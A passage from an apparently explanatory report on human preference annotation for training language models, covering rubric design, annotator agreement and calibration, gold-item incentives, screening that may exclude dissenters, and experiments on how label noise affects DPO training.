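2. Check every fact, figure and step the user asked for. If only one response gets them all right, choose it and mark it "much better".
3. Otherwise, choose the response that covers more of the request and mark it "slightly better".
4. If they are still level, choose the clearer and more useful one and mark it "slightly better". Extra advice counts only here.
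5. If they are still level, mark a tie.
6. Record the number of the step that settled the choice.

The user asked for three quantities and Response B gets one wrong, so Response A is "much better" under step 2. If 90% of annotators check the milk quantity and choose A, while the other 10% miss the mistake and choose B for its tips, two randomly chosen annotators will agree 82% of the time.

The recorded step helps the developer interpret the remaining disagreement. An annotator who chose B at step 4 overlooked the milk, while one who chose B at step 2 may have misunderstood the rubric or done the sum wrong. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators seldom record which guidelines they relied on, and proposes storing this with every label.

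A different rubric could reverse the result. HelpSteer3's annotators weigh errors by their impact, and they might treat a thick batter as a minor error because a cook can easily thin it with another 50 ml of milk. Two clear rubrics could therefore both produce high agreement on this pair while favouring opposite responses.

### Comparing two responses or scoring each one

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested a common assumption among developers that people are more consistent when they compare responses than when they score them. The study used 720 items from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Two of 33 computer science students judged each item in two formats at different times. In one format they scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both responses and chose one or neither. The researchers then converted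 each student's two scores into a preference.

| Result for two annotators | From separate scores | From direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54% | 59% |
| One has a preference and the other has none | 32% | 22% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Direct comparison produced more identical answers but also more contradictions, because fewer students ended up without a preference. The two kappas are practically the same, and each agreement rate has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so direct comparison's 5-point lead is weak evidence that it is more consistent. The published figures imply that when both students chose a side in the direct comparison, they chose the same one about 72% of the time, close to the rate among OpenAI's annotators.

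Dsouza and Kovatchev also report a kappa of 0.48 for the original scores and 0.43 for the strength and direction of preferences. The two figures measure different things, so the higher kappa for scores doesn't necessarily show an advantage for scoring. Annotators can agree that both responses to a prompt are terrible, which raises the kappa for scores, and still disagree about which one is worse.

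NVIDIA's data also support this. Weighted kappa was nearly the same for its early ratings of single responses and its unfiltered comparisons of responses from the same dataset, though the guidelines changed between the two.

Scoring did well in the student experiment partly because each student scored both responses in a pair, so any harshness cancelled out when the researchers compared the scores. A developer who can't guarantee that the same person scores both responses has a good reason to prefer direct comparison.

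Comparison may also be quicker than direct rating. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026), five people judging paintings took an average of 10.7 seconds per comparison and 27.3 seconds per direct rating. The difference is probably smaller for chatbot responses, because annotators have to read both responses before they can compare them, whereas they can take in two paintings at a glance.

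In the student experiment, individual labels often differed between formats. Students gave the same answer in both formats for 60% of items and opposite preferences for 12%. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scoring and comparing measure different things. However, the students never repeated a task in the same format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. In the three-day repeat test described earlier, people matched their own previous preferences only 68% of the time in the same format.

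The researchers' evidence that different items are difficult in each format has a similar weakness. They classified an item as ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, compared with about 0.11 for unrelated sets of that size. With only two students per item, a large gap can easily arise by chance, and this would keep the overlap low even if the same items were difficult in both formats.

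### One question or several

Splitting an overall judgement into criteria can raise agreement, and did so by about 5 to 7 points in the *Safe RLHF* data. The developer still has to combine the criteria to train a single model. If the developer always prefers the safer response, agreement on the final label will be about the same as agreement on safety, but the developer will have made the trade-off that the crowdworkers disagreed about.

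Adding criteria to a rubric doesn't always add information or improve agreement. HelpSteer2's correctness ratings almost duplicated its helpfulness ratings. Its coherence ratings were more distinct but had a much lower kappa, possibly because almost all the responses were coherent.

The layout of the questions also matters. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five layouts. They used the same 3,000 tweets in every layout and collected three labels per tweet in each. All the annotators had the same definitions and examples.

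| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

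Annotators who saw both questions on one screen gave the fewest positive labels for each. They could tick either box, both, or "neither", and some may have stopped after finding one answer that seemed good enough. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. When annotators worked through all their tweets twice, once for each question, they gave fewer positive labels for whichever question came second, perhaps because they were tired.

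The layout modestly affected models trained on these labels. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, separately on the labels from each layout and tested each version on labels from all five. Accuracy at detecting offensive language, averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 77.2% for the model trained on the one-screen labels and between 79.2% and 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

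These results show that layout changes the labels, but they don't show which layout makes annotators most consistent, because the published studies compare labels across layouts and don't measure consistency within each one. Developers still have a reason to keep the layout fixed during a campaign, since a change such as moving the overall verdict from before the criteria to after them could shift the labels and be mistaken for drift.

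### Annotators' own views or the developer's standard

How specific a rubric should be depends on whose judgement the developer wants. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own views as they would in a survey, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply one view set out in the developer's guidelines. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech would use descriptive annotation, while a social media company enforcing its content policy would use prescriptive annotation.

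In prescriptive annotation, disagreement means that an annotator made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the developer should fix either one. In descriptive annotation, disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion, so low agreement isn't necessarily a fault. But representing a population's views on each item can take dozens or hundreds of annotators, and preference datasets usually have one to five per item.

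Röttger and colleagues warn that a developer who chooses neither approach gets data that serve neither purpose well. For example, Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, as in descriptive annotation, but trained its reward model to give each response a single score, as though the crowdworkers shared one standard.

To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful. The second answered whether it met the criteria for hate speech, given only a short definition. The third answered the same question as the second, but with detailed guidelines.

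| Instructions | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines, not the wording of the question, produced the gain, since the group with the short definition was asked the same question and did no better than people giving their own views. The published figures imply that the less common label made up about 21% of labels without the detailed guidelines and about 17% with them, so the change in the balance of labels does not alone explain the rise in kappa.

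An earlier experiment also found that a definition alone did not improve reliability. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Roß, Rist and colleagues (2016) collected messages about the European refugee crisis and showed a definition of hate speech to one of two groups of internet users. Those who saw the definition partly aligned their opinions with it, but reliability was very low overall.

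In both experiments, annotators judged messages for hate speech one at a time. Detailed guidelines might help less with preference pairs, because two responses can differ in more ways than a rubric can cover. A developer could test this by randomly assigning annotators to a vague or a detailed rubric and giving both groups the same pairs.

### Hundreds of lines of rules

Very long guidelines may be hard for people to follow. At the technology company Cisco, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote a "constitution" for each category of harmful content, as described in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines of definitions, decision rules, exceptions and examples. They argue that annotators fall back on intuition because they can't keep this much detail in mind, and that language models should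 apply the rules instead.

The constitutions greatly reduced disagreement among language models. In one comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 judged whether real ChatGPT conversations contained an attempt at harassment. They disagreed on 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations with a one-paragraph definition and on 0.4 with the constitution.

However, part of that reduction could come from the constitution making harassment a rarer label. It excludes cases such as hostility towards the AI and fiction without a real target, which models often flagged under the paragraph definition. Suppose two models each flag 30 of 1,000 conversations and 15 of those flags are shared. They disagree on 30 conversations. If under a narrower definition they flag two each, with one shared, they disagree on only two. Disagreement has fallen 15-fold, but still only half of each model's flags are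 shared by the other. A fall in disagreements per 1,000 conversations therefore isn't enough alone to show that the models have become more consistent.

The evidence about people comes from a different test, in which four annotators and several language models used the full constitutions to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. The table gives the share of conversations on which three people, or three leading language models, did not all agree about whether there was an attempt to cause or obtain harm.

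| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |

The gap for harassment is about two conversations. Only non-violent crime shows a large difference, equivalent to agreement rates of about 80% for people and 94% for the models. Some of that difference may come from how people approached the task. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often marked only a related category, such as financial harm, instead of every category that applied. The models considered each category separately, and people might do better if they did the same.

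No annotators worked from the one-paragraph definitions, so the Cisco study doesn't show whether the extra detail made people more or less consistent. The hate speech experiment with 60 annotators is better evidence, and detail helped a great deal there. Guidelines could still become too long to use, but neither study shows at what length.

Adding rules can also create new conflicts. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of the cases on which the strongest models still disagreed, and found that the models had usually cited different provisions of the same constitution. For instance, a rule about slurs can conflict with an exception for educational material. A long rubric therefore needs an order of priority, as the short pancake rubric does.

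### Rubrics in use

DeepMind wrote 23 rules for its 2022 chatbot Sparrow, including bans on making threats and on pretending to have a human identity. Annotators tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. They chose between responses in a separate task, so an annotator who thinks a response is useful but breaks a rule can record both opinions instead of combining them into one choice.

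HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, scores each response against criteria written for that conversation. A group of 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and each criterion adds or subtracts points. A language model usually decides whether a response meets a criterion. Whether a response tells the user to call an ambulance is much less open to interpretation than whether it is "helpful". But physicians could still disagree about which criteria to include and how many points each deserves, and agreement on whether a response meets the criteria would not reveal that disagreement.

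The newest account of a rubric in commercial use comes from leaked OpenAI documents. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, contractors summarise what the user wanted and then score several responses from 1 to 7. The French technology site Clubic adds that contractors see four responses and must note at least three points that match or miss the intended behaviour. A score of 1 means the response is unacceptable, and 7 means it is hard to improve. Contractors also justify their choices in writing and take extra care with unsourced medical, legal or financial answers.

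Four scored responses yield up to six preference pairs, or fewer if there are ties. A contractor's strictness would cancel out within those pairs, but not if OpenAI compared scores from different contractors.

Project Lily is an example of prescriptive annotation because its documents direct contractors to reward specific behaviour, such as less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. These goals differ in how much judgement they require. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish "manifest content", which anyone can observe directly, such as a word count, from content that people can judge only by drawing on their own experience and beliefs. Contractors can count emojis, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a compliment is flattery. If they agreed 98% of the time about emojis and 65% about flattery, the average of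 about 82% would hide the low agreement on flattery, which is the more important criterion.

### Agreement on something narrower

A tight rubric may produce agreement by replacing the quality the developer cares about with something easier to judge. Kraus and Kroll retell an example from a 1999 paper on content analysis, in which researchers at UCLA developed a detailed scheme for classifying violence on television and achieved high agreement. But the scheme put America's Funniest Home Videos, a programme of household mishaps, in the same category as the action series Walker, Texas Ranger, and few viewers would consider them equally violent.

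Kraus and Kroll conclude that rigid rules can prevent annotators from using what they know about the real world. They recommend relying on concepts that most people understand, even if those concepts are hard to define. Their Cisco colleagues Berlin and Swanda recommend nearly the opposite.

A tighter rubric can raise agreement between annotators but make their labels match users' preference less often. Suppose that users as a whole favour one response in every pair. With a vague instruction, each annotator independently chooses that response 75% of the time, so two annotators agree on 62.5% of pairs. With a tight rubric, each annotator independently reaches the verdict the rubric requires 95% of the time, and agreement rises to 90.5%. If that verdict matches users' preference on only 70% of pairs, the share of labels that match users' preference falls from 75% to 68%. If the verdict matches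 on 90% of pairs, the share rises to 86%. The tight rubric increases the share only if its verdict matches users' preference on more than about 78% of pairs.

The break-even point is higher for a developer with many labels. Random mistakes under the vague instruction average out as labels accumulate, but a mismatch between the rubric and users' preferences does not. A tight rubric that improves a small dataset could therefore make a large one worse, even though the agreement rate would be 90.5% in both cases.

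A developer can estimate the match by asking a sample of users to judge some of the same pairs without the rubric. Several users need to judge each pair, since one person's choice is a noisy guide to what users as a whole prefer. The developer can then examine the pairs on which users and trained annotators consistently differ to find which rule is responsible. In the pancake example, users might prefer Response B because they value the tips and would notice a thick batter.

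However, a developer may want the narrower standard. A company that has to apply a published content policy needs labels that follow the policy, even where the public would judge differently. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let other people examine and challenge the chosen standard. Annotators given a vague instruction still apply standards, but unwritten ones.

Matching users' preferences can be the wrong goal. OpenAI is training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, and if users tend to favour replies that flatter them, a rubric that penalises flattery should produce labels that differ from users' choices. Some of the disagreement would then be intentional, and the developer would have to check whether it also occurs on pairs where neither reply is flattering.

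## How annotators are screened, trained and checked

A rubric improves labels only if annotators apply it as the developer intended, so developers test applicants, train the ones they keep, and check their work throughout labeling. Nearly all of these checks compare an annotator's choices with someone else's, so the result depends on whose choices are used as the reference.

### A calibration cycle step by step

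Practice varies, but a full cycle has seven steps.

| Step | What happens | Who sets the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Applicants judge sample pairs and may write responses | The developer's researchers or the vendor |
| Practice set | Trainees judge shared pairs under the rubric | Nobody yet, if they work without seeing the answers |
| Comparison | The developer calculates how often each trainee matches the reference labels | Researchers, ideally several working separately |
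| Discussion | Trainees and researchers explain their choices | An adjudicator, if they can't agree |
| Revision | The developer rewrites unclear rules and corrects bad reference labels | The developer, using the trainees' reasons |
| Second test | Trainees judge new pairs under the revised rubric | Researchers, with fresh labels |
| Production checks | Gold items, hidden repeats, shared pairs and reviews | The developer, the annotator's own earlier choice, other annotators and the vendor, respectively |

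Suppose a user writes "Please improve my CV" but forgets to attach it. Response A asks for the CV, and Response B gives a general template with ten tips. Two researchers separately prefer A, so A becomes the reference label, but 7 of 12 trainees choose B.

Most trainees chose B when the reference answer was A, which suggests that they made a mistake. In the discussion, they point out that the rubric favours the response that covers more of the request, and that B covers more. The researchers can add a rule for requests with missing information, or decide that the trainees are right and change the reference. If the researchers only announce that the answer is A, trainees won't learn how to judge responses when a user asks for a holiday plan without giving a destination.

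A second agreement test after group discussion needs new pairs, because agreement on the discussed pairs partly measures memory. An adjudicator, usually a senior annotator or a researcher, can settle the pairs still in dispute. The final label then reflects one person's view, so the developer should keep the original votes and check whether the adjudicator always sides with the same people.

### What developers have documented

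OpenAI's summarisation project followed most of this cycle. Stiennon and colleagues compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few hired annotators before drafting the instructions. New annotators then went through paid training, and the researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers' choices.

During production, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. The researchers also showed annotators cases of disagreement, held office hours and video calls, answered questions in a chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. To watch for drift, they tracked how often annotators preferred human-written summaries to those of an early model, and the share stayed roughly constant.

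The written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but described weighing them against each other as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". Annotators therefore had to learn some of the researchers' preferences from examples.

One annotator's "fairly sure" on the nine-point confidence scale might be as reliable as another's "certain", so the researchers also set a separate confidence threshold for each annotator. Above that threshold, they expected the annotator's labels to match their own 80% of the time. They used only these labels to choose between reward models.

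For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often applicants agreed with the researchers when ranking responses and flagging sensitive content, which included anything toxic, sexual, violent or political. Applicants also wrote responses to sensitive prompts and reported which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

Meta gave applicants for its *Llama 2* annotation work four tests, covering language skills, sensitive topics, judging responses and writing them. In the judging test, applicants answered 31 questions and had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. If the questions are independent, an applicant with a 90% chance of matching the team on each one would pass 81% of the time, and an applicant with an 84% chance would pass only 43% of the time. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of summary comparisons. At that rate of agreement, an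 applicant would pass about 5% of the time, so a pass mark this high makes sense only if the questions have clear answers.

HelpSteer2 relied more on its vendor, Scale AI. Wang and colleagues report that at least two people reviewed every annotation, in addition to automated checks, and that the vendor removed the work of annotators whom it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others. Annotators rated the two responses to a prompt in succession, which helped them score both on the same scale. If the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more rated the response. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth needed the two extra ratings. HelpSteer2 mostly checked annotators against one another, whereas OpenAI and Meta checked theirs against their own staff.

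None of these accounts shows which step worked. In OpenAI's earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, annotators liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, while the researchers thought those summaries were poor. In the later project, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one part of the data. By then OpenAI had closer contact with its annotators, but it had also started collecting labels in large batches and was using bigger models, so the summaries were different.

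Screening and training can also produce the same rise in average agreement with the reference. Suppose half of a group of trainees match the reference 80% of the time and the other half 60%, for an average of 70%. Dismissing the weaker half raises the average to 80% without anyone improving. Training that raises everyone by 10 points also brings the average to 80%, but the group stays twice as large. A developer could separate the two effects by training a random half of the successful applicants, then testing all of them on the same new pairs.

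Neither step guarantees agreement. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, notes that agreement can stay low even after screening.

### Controlled trials of training

The best evidence on training raters comes from personnel assessment, where managers rate employees. In frame-of-reference training, trainees learn what each dimension of performance means and see examples of good, average and poor behaviour. They then rate practice cases and learn how their ratings compare with experts' ratings. This procedure closely resembles the practice set and discussion in a preference annotation campaign.

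Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal*, combined the available trials and found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. A later meta-analysis by Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), *Rater Training Revisited*, found an improvement of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained person is more accurate than about 80% of untrained people on the first estimate and 69% on the second. The second estimate is the better guide because it includes many more studies.

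Even the smaller effect is substantial, but these trials generally measure accuracy as closeness to expert ratings, and the training teaches people to rate as the experts do. The trials therefore show that people can learn a reference standard, but they do not test whether the standard is right. Many also tested students on recorded performances soon after training, so they provide little evidence about annotation campaigns that last for months.

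Learning can also be uneven. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2023) followed 30 novice examiners through four rounds of a certification programme for an English writing test at an American university. Their agreement, consistency and severity changed in three stages instead of improving steadily. The researchers compare this to language learning, and the study's keywords include "u-shaped learning curve", in which performance dips before it recovers. A developer who dismisses trainees for doing poorly on a second test might lose people who would have recovered. All 30 examiners took the programme, so the study can't show how much they would have improved through practice alone.

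In *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) collected about 68,000 annotations from online workers on subjective tasks of varying difficulty. Screening workers for relevant abilities and training them to classify material both improved accuracy over the control conditions. These methods could also do better than elaborate payment rules designed to reward honest answers.

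*Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow et al., 2012) tested whether feedback improves crowd work. Workers reviewed six products they owned. Some received expert feedback, some assessed their own work, and some received no immediate feedback. Both expert feedback and self-assessment led to better reviews than no immediate feedback. Self-assessment costs much less than an expert's time, so a preference campaign could try asking annotators to check their own choices against the rubric. However, writing a review is a different skill from choosing between two responses, and the study did not measure how either kind of assessment affects a model trained on the resulting data.

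Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring Quality in Crowdsourced Search Relevance Evaluation*, trained workers to judge search results and varied how often each answer was correct in the training questions. Workers did best when each answer was correct equally often. For preference pairs, this suggests that the longer response should be correct about as often as the shorter one in training, or trainees may learn to choose by length.

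### Gold items and bonuses

Training has little effect on an annotator who knows the rubric but stops reading carefully. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* using a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party pays another whose effort it can't observe. The company announces a payment rule, and the annotator then chooses the level of effort that best balances expected pay against the burden of working harder.

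Suppose an annotator gets 95% of gold items right when reading carefully and 50% when guessing. The company mixes in 20 gold items and pays a bonus for at least 15 correct answers.

| Share of pairs read carefully | Average gold score | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | 95% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 52% |
| 0% | 50% | 2% |

The bonus rules out pure guessing, but an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs still usually gets it. Raising the pass mark to 18 lowers that annotator's chance to 46%. But a fully careful annotator then misses the bonus 8% of the time through bad luck, and the model assumes people want higher pay for taking this risk.

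More gold items make the test more reliable, but they also let annotators relax a little while remaining fairly sure of passing. Liu and colleagues prove that a company using such a bonus falls short of one that can observe effort directly by an amount proportional to

1 / √(n × log n)

where n is the number of gold items. Going from 100 to 400 items cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 2.3. If pay instead rises in proportion to the share of checks passed, the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, and the same increase cuts it by a factor of four. The drawback is that a proportional rule gives the company less precise control over how much effort annotators choose.

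Under the model, a good gold item has a clear answer and looks like an ordinary pair. The researchers' example of an unclear item is a pair of reasonable essays on the history of the bed, because a careful annotator could choose either. An item containing the instruction "please select Response 2" has a clear answer but is easy to spot, so an annotator could read only those items properly. The researchers recommend using a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

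To find candidates, they score each pair by how certain an existing reward model is:

certainty = 2 × |P − 0.5|

where P is the reward model's probability that people prefer the first response. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model matched the existing labels on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Some errors could remain, and a reward model trained on earlier annotators' labels may share their biases. If those annotators favoured padded answers, an annotator who rightly rejects padding could lose the bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts make the final selection.

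Ninety people recruited through the survey site Prolific took part in a test of the two kinds of gold item. Each person judged which response was safer in nine pairs, two of which were gold items. Half of the participants saw gold items that looked like any other pair, and the rest saw the same two pairs with an instruction to select a particular response.

| Gold items | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both gold items right | At least one gold item wrong | Gap |
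|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking gold items better identify careful annotators. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the gaps differ by only about 4 points, and with seven pairs per person that difference has a standard error of at least about 5 points. Someone clicking at random would also pass two gold items a quarter of the time.

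The experiment doesn't show that bonuses make people more careful, because both groups could earn the same one. The other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too, so the results may not apply to close pairs, where misreading the rubric is more likely.

### Paying for consistency

Gold items work only where an answer is clear. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare two checks that can use ordinary pairs, matching an expert's labels and matching the annotator's own earlier labels. If η is the share of pairs that an annotator reads carefully, then in both cases

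match rate = (1 + c × η) / 2

where c is 1 if a careful annotator always matches and 0 if the match is no better than chance. Suppose careful annotators match the expert 63% of the time, so that c is 0.26. Guessing on a fifth of the pairs lowers the match rate only to about 60%, which is hard to detect in a small sample.

The researchers calculated how many pairs a company would need to check, using preference probabilities from four real datasets or from models fitted to them. On three of the datasets, keeping errors reasonably low took roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator, even for an ideal checker who knew what share of people preferred each response. The fourth, where most preferences were clear, took far fewer. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and an expert has to check several hundred of them, the company might do better to have the expert label new pairs.

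Differences in taste between annotator and expert don't affect checks that use hidden repeats. In their main comparison of payment rules, Liu and colleagues assume that careful annotators repeat 99% of their choices, which makes c 0.98. They report similar patterns for other values, but the three-day test described earlier found only 68% consistency, which makes c 0.36 if everyone in that test was careful. For annotators who read 90% of pairs carefully, a company would then need about 30 times as many repeats as at 0.98 to measure effort equally well.

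Repeats are more informative than expert checks only if their c is higher. OpenAI's summarisation annotators matched researchers 77% of the time, which gives a c of 0.54, assuming all the annotators were careful. A company with that match rate and 68% repeat consistency would learn more from expert checks than from repeats.

Paying for consistency could also reward a shortcut. An annotator who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent without reading either one. The model doesn't cover this case because it assumes careless annotators choose at random. Gold items on which the shorter response is clearly better would catch the habit, so the two checks work best together.

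The comparison of payment rules is also a calculation. The preference probabilities came from real data, but the researchers assumed how much annotators dislike effort and uncertain pay. A company would need to randomly assign annotators to different contracts to test the predicted advantage of proportional pay.

### Removing errors without removing dissent

A test based on a small group's judgements can reject careful people who disagree with that group. Suppose an entry test has 40 pairs, and 12 of them depend on a value judgement, such as how blunt a response about religion should be. A fifth of the applicants take the opposite view to the researchers on all 12. If careful applicants express their own view 90% of the time, those who agree with the researchers match the researchers' answers on 90% of pairs, and those who disagree match them on 66%. An applicant who agrees with the researchers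 but guesses on 60% of the pairs also scores 66%.

If the pass mark is 30, nearly all of the careful majority pass, but only about 4% of the dissenters do. The guesser has a better chance, 15%, because guessing makes scores vary more. Among careful annotators, dissenters fall from 20% of applicants to about 1% of those hired. The remaining annotators will agree more, but the developer can't tell from the scores how much of the increase came from excluding informed disagreement.

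Feedback from ordinary users can contain similar errors. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that a chatbot company can't insert gold items into users' conversations or ask users to judge the same responses twice. They propose showing each user responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while users who click at random should choose each about half the time.

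The main version of the method assumes that attentive users would favour the stronger model at the same average rate. If that rate is 70%, a careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers may be misclassified. Such a user chooses each model half the time, which looks the same as clicking at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails. Grouping by topic would not separate two users who ask the same questions but want different kinds of answer.

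InstructGPT's screening carried a related risk because it tested whether applicants agreed with researchers about sensitive content, and people with different backgrounds may reasonably disagree about what is judgemental or offensive. However, the lower agreement among screened annotators, mentioned earlier, does not suggest that screening made them think alike.

A developer can reduce the risk by calibrating annotators on facts and on how to read the rubric, but not on value judgements. Trainees would need to match the reference answers on whether a response invents a source, ignores part of the request or breaks a written rule. They would also compare responses on humour, bluntness or political tone, but those answers would not count towards passing.

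In the example, this leaves 28 scored pairs. With a pass mark of 21, more than 99% of careful applicants pass, whatever their values. The applicant who guesses on 60% of pairs passes 21% of the time, up from 15%, because the test is shorter. Adding factual pairs would correct this.

The division between questions of fact and questions of values isn't always clear. Whether a medical answer contains a false statement is a factual question, but whether it should mention a rare and frightening side effect is partly a question of values. Some developers also need annotators to apply a published policy even when they personally dislike it, and it is appropriate to train them in how to interpret that policy. If annotators are left to apply their own values, the developer must later decide how to combine conflicting labels.

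Hidden repeats can help distinguish careful dissenters from careless annotators among people who fail the original test. In the example, a careful dissenter would repeat about 82% of their choices and the guesser about 55%. A developer could hire a random sample of failed applicants for a short trial, give each person 40 repeats, and ask them to explain in writing each choice that differs from the reference. If many of them are consistent and give good reasons, the entry test is rejecting people whose labels the developer may need.

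## Training experiments that vary noise and agreement

Researchers have tested in two ways whether higher agreement among annotators leads to a better model. Some reverse a random share of the labels in a dataset. Others leave the labels unchanged and compare models trained on pairs that annotators agreed on with models trained on pairs they disagreed on. Random reversals did severe damage only at noise rates above about 40%, and the pairs with the highest agreement did not make the best training set overall.

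### Reversing labels at random

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and replying in Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. For each prompt, T5-Large wrote eight responses, which made four pairs. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human labels, used its scores to label each pair, and treated those labels as correct.

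The researchers corrupted these labels in three ways, at noise rates from 5% to 50%. Random noise reversed every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise drew each label from a Bradley-Terry model, so close pairs had more errors than clear ones. For Gaussian noise, they added random errors to the scores before comparing them, similar to the errors an inaccurate reward model might make. This also put most of the wrong labels on close pairs.

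The outcome measure was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's response scored higher than the original model's. When the noise rate was below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%. With completely random labels, the win rate fell below 50%, so training made the model worse.

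This pattern fits the effective-number formula. If each of the 93,000 summarisation entries supplied four pairs, the researchers had about 370,000 pairs, equivalent under the formula to about 60,000 error-free labels at 30% noise but fewer than 4,000 at 45%. A developer with only 10,000 pairs would have about 1,600 effective labels at 30% noise, so in a smaller campaign a steep decline might begin at a much lower noise rate.

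Gao and colleagues describe 20 to 40% of preference labels as noisy, which would put some campaigns close to the steep part of the curve. But part of that range comes from how often crowdworkers disagree with experts, which overstates the noise rate if experts also make mistakes. If all disagreement were random error, the 60 to 80% agreement in most published datasets would imply noise rates of about 11 to 28%, and a noise rate of 40% would mean only 52% agreement. Raising agreement from 63% to 73% would cut the noise rate by about 8 points, which on this curve would raise the win rate by less than 8 points.

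At the same noise rate, all three kinds of noise did similar harm, even though an error on a near-tie should matter less than an error on a clear pair. However, Gao and colleagues could reach high noise rates with the stochastic method only by also corrupting clear pairs. Their published settings for summarisation imply the following error rates.

| Overall noise rate | Random noise, any pair | Stochastic noise, score gap of 1 | Stochastic noise, score gap of 4 |
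|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 25% | 1% |
| 40% | 40% | 44% | 26% |

At 20% noise, the two methods put their errors on very different pairs, but neither did much damage. At 40%, the damage was severe, but the methods differed less in where they put their errors. The similar results therefore don't show that errors on close pairs are as harmful as errors on clear ones.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) later repeated part of this experiment on a larger model in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. They reversed 20%, 30% or 40% of labels at random in the same summarisation data and in Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained Llama-2-7B on the corrupted labels. GPT-5.1 compared each model's responses to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same labels. The table gives wins minus losses,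 in percentage points.

| Training method | Summaries: 20%, 30%, 40% reversed | Conversations: 20%, 30%, 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO, the correction by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | +33, +41, +41 | +25, +33, +22 |
| Learned weight for each pair | +48, +53, +50 | +45, +61, +24 |
| Conservative DPO, which softens every label | −22, −24, −15 | −21, −21, −9 |

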